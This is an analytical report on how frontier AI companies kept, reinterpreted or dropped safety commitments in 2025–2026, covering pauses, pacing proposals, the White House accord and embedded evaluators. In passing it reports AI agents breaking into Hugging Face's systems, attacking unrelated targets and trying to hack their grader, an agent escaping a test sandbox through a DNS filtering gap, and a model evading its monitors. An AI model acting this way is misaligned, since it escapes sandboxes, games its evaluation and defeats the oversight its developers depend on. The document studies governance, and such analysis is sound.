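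In an update that April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause development whenever it thought it should. But every company has that freedom, and rivals can't base plans on it as they could on a promise.

### The company's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that tests were less conclusive than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Evidence this unclear was unlikely to persuade other companies or governments to act.

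The second reason was that American politics had turned from safety rules toward competitiveness and growth. The third was that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. A report from the research organization RAND described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

These reasons reflect a familiar collective action problem. If careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research on the best models. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

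Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet had to choose between pausing and falling behind. It had introduced its third level of safeguards in May 2025 at what it called a reasonable cost. It dropped the promise because it expected that keeping it would become too expensive.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, says that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely regard the rewrite of its policy as a broken commitment, and asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, is more sympathetic and prefers honesty about a company's constraints to promises the company won't keep.

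Both views have some merit. Anthropic had always reserved the right to change its policy, and it published the new text and its reasons for the change. But a promise to pause is useful to other companies only if the company that made it keeps it even when pausing would hurt its business. Rivals have little reason to rely on a promise that the company can withdraw as that moment approaches.

Anthropic revised its commitment openly, which at least told its rivals what its position was. It might instead have weakened the commitment without anyone noticing. It had never fully defined its two highest levels of safeguards, and it admits that it could have defined them in a way that made compliance easy. That would have kept the wording of the commitment but required much less of the company.

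Smaller revisions attract much less attention. In May 2025, the same month it introduced its third level of safeguards, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as employees with regular access to model weights. It argued that the relevant threats didn't require this protection. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks, arguing that it didn't fit the definition of severe harm. Both companies listed these changes publicly, but a rival would have had to read the documents closely to notice them.

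### When the company interprets its own rules

When a rule is unclear, a company can do less without rewriting it. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing it without the safeguards that the company's own framework required against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. If the accusation was right, OpenAI also broke California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

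OpenAI replied that it was complying with the law and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It interpreted the framework as requiring the safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have this ability.

The disagreement arises from the layout of a table. In the row for High cybersecurity, the column describing the risk includes the words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". The column listing the safeguards requires protection against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company, but doesn't mention autonomy. A second table's entry on long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any tracked category, which could mean every High model or only those that are also autonomous.

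The watchdog's reading is the plainer one, because the list of safeguards contains no exception. OpenAI's reading also makes some sense, since a model that can't act on its own for long is less likely to do serious damage by itself. The framework gives nobody outside the company a role in settling such questions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether the rules cover a model when this is unclear, and company leaders make the final decisions about safeguards.

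California's attorney general could ask a court to decide whether OpenAI broke its promise, which was impossible when the framework was purely voluntary. Until a court rules, other developers can see the dispute but can't tell who is right. They may still conclude that interpreting their own rules in their favor carries little risk.

### Safety reports that came late or not at all

In the 2023 White House commitments, AI companies promised to publish reports on significant new models. They usually do this in a model card or system card, which describes a model's abilities, the tests it went through and the risks that remain. Three models released in 2025 had no such card at launch.

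| Model | Release | Safety report | Company's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Short model card about three weeks later | The first release was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No separate system card | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Model card about six weeks later | A safety adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |

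Google defended itself by calling the model "experimental", although the public could already use it. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them. Critics of xAI wanted to see its test results, but its adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said that tests had taken place and gave them no results to check.

OpenAI's answer depended on what counts as a frontier model. Its revised framework came out the day after GPT-4.1. The Decoder reported that OpenAI planned to release reports on capabilities and safeguards alongside each new model, but the framework promises to publish results only for "major deployments". The framework covers "every frontier model" that OpenAI plans to release, without defining the term. This wording lets OpenAI skip a report and maintain that it never promised one.

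A missing report is easy to overlook because the company announces nothing that others could respond to. People who follow the industry noticed these three within days, but a missing report for a less prominent model might go unnoticed. A late report is also less useful, since outsiders can't question the company's tests until people are already using the model.

Lapses in the tests themselves are even harder to detect. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In another area, it had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin its policy called for. Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk. It extended the interval between tests to six months, partly to avoid rushed work. Outsiders would probably never have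 learned of the lapses if the company had not reported them.

OpenAI did publish promptly when it released GPT-6 Astra, its most dangerous model to date. Its *Safety overview* (2026) and a full system card appeared on 3 September 2026, the day of the release. The overview included the findings that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's and that the model could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to.

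### OpenAI's training pause in August 2026

Astra was also a test of whether OpenAI would keep a promise when doing so put it at a disadvantage. In August 2026, news outlets reported that the company had paused its largest training run over a possible "Critical" rating. OpenAI did pause the run, but the rating was only one of the reasons, and the company did not confirm the rating until after the run had resumed.

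| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's models break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. OpenAI then pauses some training for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out a Critical rating for Astra in cybersecurity |
| 18 August | It discloses the two-week pause, and that its largest planned run is still on hold |
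| 28 August | It restarts the large run |
| 1 September | It confirms the Critical rating |
| 3 September | It releases Astra |

The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training rewards its successes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says this pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra. The company held back the larger runs, meant for future versions of Astra, until it had set stricter safety and security standards for them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down.

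It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its framework exactly. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause only in activities involving Astra that didn't yet meet its new security controls, and other work on the model continued. OpenAI could argue that it hadn't yet confirmed the rating, or that the new controls were the safeguards the framework required. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but on 18 August it still described an update as a future step.

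OpenAI did keep the main part of its promise, which was to strengthen its safeguards before release and accept the delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown, and quoted a White House official who said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about it.

OpenAI said the cost and delays to its research were great but gave no total. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. *OpenAI Suspends Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks* (Liu, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that chief executive Sam Altman expected the pause to delay later models but not the next one.

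OpenAI was also under commercial pressure. Liu reports that its revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was more than $11.5 billion. A company in that position has strong reasons not to delay its products, so the pause is better evidence of commitment than a similar step by a comfortable market leader would be.

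Skeptics quoted by Liu pointed out that outsiders couldn't verify what OpenAI had done. Some suspected marketing, and one suggested that "paused for safety" could become a convenient explanation for a training run that was going badly. The delay was also short, since Astra came out 27 days after OpenAI first raised the possibility of a Critical rating. And OpenAI had good reasons to improve its security even without a framework, because its models had just broken into another company's systems.

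OpenAI soon paused training again, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). On 20 September, an AI agent in a closed test environment found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, and used it to reach an outside chatbot. Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI Again Suspends Frontier Model Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that staff received it three minutes later. The company paused the training and testing of its latest models and decided not to resume the affected run. This was more expensive than waiting two weeks, because abandoning a run wastes much of the computing power already spent on it.

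### Whether one company's retreat led to another's

Escape clauses about rivals appeared at Anthropic in October 2024, Google DeepMind in February 2025 and OpenAI in April 2025. The later companies may have copied the earlier ones. OpenAI certainly read its rivals' policies, because it notes that two of its new internal reports parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. It could have borrowed the escape clause in the same way. But OpenAI doesn't credit anyone for the clause, and all three companies had the same reason to worry about careless competitors, so they could have arrived at it separately.

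Anthropic's 2026 revision differs because the company was responding to what it expected rivals to do. It did not name a competitor whose weaker rules had forced the change. The simple unravelling model leaves out this problem because it begins with a company that actually leaves. If each company expects the others to give in to pressure, all of them can weaken their commitments before anyone has broken one.

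The revision doesn't appear to have led many other companies to make similar ones. OpenAI didn't mention it in any of its four announcements about Astra between 7 August and 3 September, and was tightening its safeguards in those weeks, six months after Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. Other companies may have responded less visibly, for example by leaving a similar promise out of their next framework, which would be very hard to detect.

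Anthropic slowed some work that summer, although no promise required it to. According to Beijing Business Today, after finding that its models had reached outside systems during security tests, it paused non-essential training, froze the settings of some training environments and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability. Anthropic and OpenAI held back some training within a few months of each other, although only OpenAI's framework still required a halt at a set level of danger. Each had recently had an embarrassing accident, which explains the timing better than its written policy or the other company's example.

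## The September 2026 calls to slow down and the White House accord

After a summer of accidents and training pauses, the heads of four leading American AI companies agreed on a single Saturday that AI development should slow down, but none of them said by how much. Over the next three months, Anthropic and OpenAI arranged for outside evaluators to work inside their companies, six companies signed a safety accord at the White House, and new models kept coming out every few weeks.

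### Nine hours on 12 September

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports when other AI leaders responded to Dario Amodei's essay. Elon Musk quoted it on X about an hour after it was published and added "Dario is right." Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. At 12:30 p.m., OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he agreed with Amodei on the need to pace frontier AI development. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay pointed toward the right path, though the details still needed work.

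In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. According to the statement, every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

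OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems that same month. Days before Amodei's essay, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that people who build these systems sincerely believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), Anthropic's alignment lead, Evan Hubinger, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10%.

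Congressional elections were also seven weeks away. Some legislators were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set.

All four leaders faced these pressures at once, so the timing alone can't prove that they influenced one another. The same was true of the banks that left their climate alliance. But the other three leaders were explicitly answering Amodei, so he at least determined which day they spoke and which proposal they endorsed.

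### What Amodei proposed

Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because companies were using it to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

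When campaigners first called for a pause in 2023, Amodei saw little point in one. Models were too weak to deceive anyone or launch a cyberattack, so researchers could not have used the extra time to study how to prevent such behavior. Researchers can now do that work, and he thinks another year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Under his plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

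The plan has three steps, each needing agreement from more parties than the last. A company can take the first step alone by giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Next, frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies.

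The American lead over China limits how much the second step can achieve. Berkowitz quotes Amodei as writing that if companies in democracies slow down by more than that lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed "will pull ahead, creating significant national security risk".

If American companies are eight months ahead, they can delay by up to eight months in total before a Chinese rival that never slows catches up. But Amodei wants a year or two, so unless the lead is that long, his second step can't provide enough time without the third.

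In his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei urged the United States to keep its export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei supports three bills on the subject. Tighter controls could lengthen the American lead over China and give American companies more room to slow down, but they might also make China less willing to cooperate.

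Amodei thinks some international agreements are much more feasible than others, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He considers a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the easiest. Getting rival countries to test models for dangerous abilities before release would be harder, and agreeing on a "speed limit" for AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped each side's missiles but left both with a deterrent. He later welcomed the White House's steps toward an incident-reporting hotline with China, a more modest measure than any of these.

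### What each leader promised

Agreeing with the essay committed nobody to much. Only Amodei and Altman promised to do anything specific.

| Leader | Specific promise | Position on slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Employee-like access for outside evaluators, whatever rivals did | In favor, through coordination between companies, some of it with government support |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | The same access, once Anthropic had promised it; no sale of shares to the public in 2026 | In favor, with no amount or date |
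| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | None | "Dario is right" |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | None | In favor of the direction, with details to be settled |

Altman told Fortune that OpenAI had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. Postponing a share sale is a real sacrifice, but it doesn't slow the training of any model. All four leaders supported slowing down on terms similar to those Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted by July, when both endorsed a slowdown that other companies would join.

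That night, David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised the Trump administration on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Regulatory capture means that an industry gets rules written for its own benefit.

Sacks's test is worse at exposing insincerity than he suggests. In a prisoners' dilemma, a company that wants everyone to slow down still loses by slowing down alone, so its refusal reveals little about its motives. Slowing down alone would be stronger evidence of sincerity, because a company that only wanted favorable rules would be unlikely to give up so much for them.

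Critics also argued that a joint slowdown could benefit the companies already ahead. According to Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares.

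A leading company that slows down by three months keeps its lead if every other company does the same, but its rivals gain three months on it if it slows down alone. Anthropic would therefore give up much less in a joint slowdown, which gives weaker competitors a reason to distrust the proposal even if Amodei is sincere. Gavin Baker, a technology investor quoted by Olson, believed that Amodei was sincere and that his proposals would also be good for his business.

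### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

A company can generally delay its own products without breaking antitrust law, but agreeing with competitors to do so could be illegal. Munich Re cited a similar risk when it left the insurers' climate alliance. Amodei wrote that some of the coordination that would help most was "legally challenging" and would need government support.

An older GovAI proposal, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*, has the same problem. It suggested that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities should pause some of its work and notify other developers, which would then pause related work. They would all resume once they had adequate safeguards. A failed test would determine what stops and when, so the companies wouldn't need to agree on a general pace. Such an agreement might be easier to defend in court than a limit on overall progress,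 but it would still involve competitors stopping work together.

Some people think companies exaggerate the legal obstacle. Altman said that OpenAI didn't have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposed a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

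Much of what companies have discussed needs no antitrust exemption, because a developer acting alone can invite evaluators in, delay a release or stop using a new model for research. Antitrust law matters most for a mutual limit on the pace of development, which is also the measure that would remove each company's fear of being overtaken. But if an exemption let companies discuss release dates with one another, they could use the same meetings to protect their profits.

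A law that slowed every developer would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than an agreement among themselves. Amodei's second essay proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. He wanted any federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states could exceed, and he didn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

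### Whether development slowed

Olson reports that global markets dipped on the Monday after the calls as investors considered what an AI slowdown would do to economies. The companies' releases from October to early December show little sign of such a slowdown.

| Company | Releases after 12 September |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Carbon for selected users on 28 October; Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks |
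| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in mid-November, about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November |

The testing firm Artificial Analysis titled its report on the new Gemini model *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). By then, the firm ranked Anthropic's Fable 5.2 first among all models and OpenAI's new Astra second. In September, Karpf had complained that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. The company went ahead with the sale on 19 November and raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

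Release dates are an imperfect measure of pace. Companies may have trained many of their October releases before Amodei wrote his essay, and a slowdown in training would take months to show. A company could also hold back its best models. In late November, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. But if a company uses an unreleased model to build the next one, withholding it does nothing about the self-improvement that worries Amodei.

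Amodei's second essay contained the first specific number, a 14-day waiting period that Anthropic will adopt alone as an experiment. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait that long before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei also proposed a legally required waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for all frontier developers, which a government agency could extend.

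Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that if Anthropic is six generations of models away from losing control of its AI, a 14-day wait for each generation would add only 84 days in total. By the same calculation, the proposed legal minimum would add 360 to 540 days, close to the year or two that Amodei wants.

Even 84 days is too generous, as Häggström's assumption that no progress happens during the wait makes clear. Researchers can go on working with the previous model. If the new model would let them work g times as fast, a wait of T days delays them by only:

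delay = T × (1 − 1/g)

If a new model doubles the speed of research, g is 2, and a 14-day wait sets research back seven days. Over six generations, the delay adds up to 42 days.

Häggström thinks that a company at risk of destroying the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. Supporters call this view SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Häggström reports that Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin defended it that autumn against an essay titled *Against SURA*. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. However, he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

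The two-week wait partly answers Sacks, since it doesn't depend on rivals or the government. But it is such a small burden for Anthropic that it is weak evidence of what the company would do if restraint required a large sacrifice. The small burden also makes the wait easier for other developers to copy, but Amodei's offer was only days old at the start of December, so they had had little time to do so.

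### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump met technology executives and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred name for AI). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which mainly makes AI chips.

The accord contains four commitments, none of which limits the pace of development. Each company promised to put technical controls on its models, have an internal team monitor them, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board review the results. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way to enforce the commitments. Trump called the accord "morally binding". In Han and colleagues' model of an AI race, a pledge without a penalty changes little.

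The original text gave no dates. In early December, the companies agreed on dates with the government's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
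| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting at which independent board members check compliance |

The dates make it easier to notice when a company does nothing. They are less useful for judging how well a company acts, because no date requires the auditor to finish any work, and "aim to hold" allows a company to miss the last deadline without breaking its commitment. If companies also write the minimum standards themselves, an honest auditor could approve weak controls, as could have happened in the chemical industry.

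Still, the accord calls for more outside checking than the 2023 White House commitments, which included no way to verify whether companies kept their promises. xAI, which had not signed the 2023 commitments, also joined the accord.

Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but not in 2026, and it is unclear why. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* lists executives from all six signatories at the meeting but none from Microsoft or Amazon, so the two may have been left out rather than refusing to sign. Both had already published safety frameworks, and Microsoft signed a different pledge in Paris six weeks later. The French developer Mistral and the leading Chinese companies did not sign either, which is expected because the accord was between the American government and American companies.

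Supporters of the accord included Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who told reporters that "this is a start", and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who saw no conflict between innovation and safety. In November, Amodei cited the accord as support for steps similar to his own proposal for evaluators.

In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal, director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks, because the American people bear the consequences of unsafe decisions.

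Recent events at OpenAI supported the critics' doubts about self-policing, since an internal monitoring team helps only if executives listen to it. Duball notes that around the time of the meeting, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored its own staff's security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation, though Duball writes that Trump continued to oppose federal legislation. If companies expect binding rules based on the accord, they have reason to meet its deadlines now and to keep its requirements vague.

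### A different set of companies in Paris

On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, an initiative of French president Emmanuel Macron. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate".

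| | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| Google and Meta | Signed | Did not sign |
| Microsoft | Did not sign | Signed |
| Outside checks | Hire an auditor | Testing "where appropriate" |
| Deadlines | 31 December and 31 January | None |
| Common limits on risk | None | None |

The United States and China also stayed out of the Paris Call. Google and Meta may have been reluctant to join an international pledge that their own government had not signed, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it anyway. Meta had also refused to sign the European Union's code of practice the year before.

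Ten companies signed the Paris Call and six signed the White House accord, but the accord's commitments are more demanding. The Chinese government has joined neither pledge, so neither eases the limit that Amodei derived from the American lead.

### Evaluators inside the companies

One proposal in Amodei's first essay, on independent evaluation, did spread. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, had already said that frontier developers should engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. In September, Amodei went further by offering evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models.

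Access during development matters because some of the worst incidents happened before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and an evaluator who received only the finished model would not have seen this. Evaluators with access during development could also make it harder for a developer to build a lead in secret, as Fudenberg and Koh suggested.

On 15 October, Anthropic gave six people from METR this kind of access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

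| | Anthropic | OpenAI | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six people from METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | An external auditor for each company |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organization | No employee-like access among the December deadlines |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto METR's reports | The organizations publish independently | No date for a report |
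| Company's control over reports | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays | Not covered by the December deadlines |

OpenAI has more evaluators, but Anthropic's terms for METR look stronger. An agreed scope could keep an evaluator away from an awkward project, and a delayed report might appear only after the model was already in use. However, Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish, so it relies heavily on METR.

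Olson reports that skeptics in the industry doubt METR is independent enough, pointing to a long list of financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic. Many safety research organizations employ former Anthropic or OpenAI employees and accept free use of the companies' models. OpenAI reduced its dependence on any single organization by choosing four, though METR is one of them.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objected that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI has no such power. INPO's inspectors lacked it too, but the utilities' insurer and a federal agency backed them.

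Embedded evaluators can penalize a developer mainly by publishing what they find, so any limits on publication weaken that penalty. California's attorney general might also use a critical report to argue that a developer had broken its own safety framework.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have anything similar. Under the accord, they have until 31 December to hire an auditor, who could have much less access than METR has. Microsoft and Amazon have no such deadline.

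### Why evaluators spread faster than restraint

OpenAI's promise to accept evaluators is one of the clearest cases of one AI company following another. Altman called Amodei's proposal a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same, though no shared deadline or law required it. OpenAI acted as a company with a threshold of one would, making its promise after one other company had already committed itself.

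OpenAI may not have needed much persuasion. It had recently let METR, one of the evaluators it later chose, investigate the Hugging Face incident, and it urgently needed to restore trust. Amodei's example may have affected the timing of OpenAI's decision more than the decision itself.

Working with evaluators is also a small burden compared with slowing down. A company has to protect its secrets and have staff answer questions, but it doesn't have to give up months of progress. Because the evaluators come from outside organizations, the company also doesn't have to let a competitor's engineers into its offices, which nuclear utilities did.

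A company that lets in independent evaluators gets some of the benefits. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in and that Anthropic's share prospectus warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Evaluators could help a company show that it had taken reasonable care, but they could also produce evidence against it, which may be one reason for companies to insist on redactions.

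Amodei thinks that competition for staff spreads safety practices too. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down. He writes in his second essay that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice to improve their chances at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care. Amodei is also an interested party, and he gives no figures.

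Slowing down benefits a company much less than taking in evaluators does, so it looks more like a prisoners' dilemma than a tipping game. September's events come unusually close to testing whether that difference matters. One essay contained both proposals, and the four leaders who endorsed it faced the same election and public alarm. Those shared pressures can't explain why two companies soon took in evaluators while the only specific limit on pace was Anthropic's 14 days.

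The comparison is imperfect, because a company can give evaluators employee-like access within a few weeks, while a slowdown takes longer to arrange and to detect. This kind of access also hasn't spread across the industry, since only Anthropic and OpenAI have granted it. The next evidence will be how much access Google, Meta and xAI give the auditors they hire by the end of December. If they grant employee-like access, which the deadlines don't require, Anthropic and OpenAI's example will have influenced them more than the accord did.
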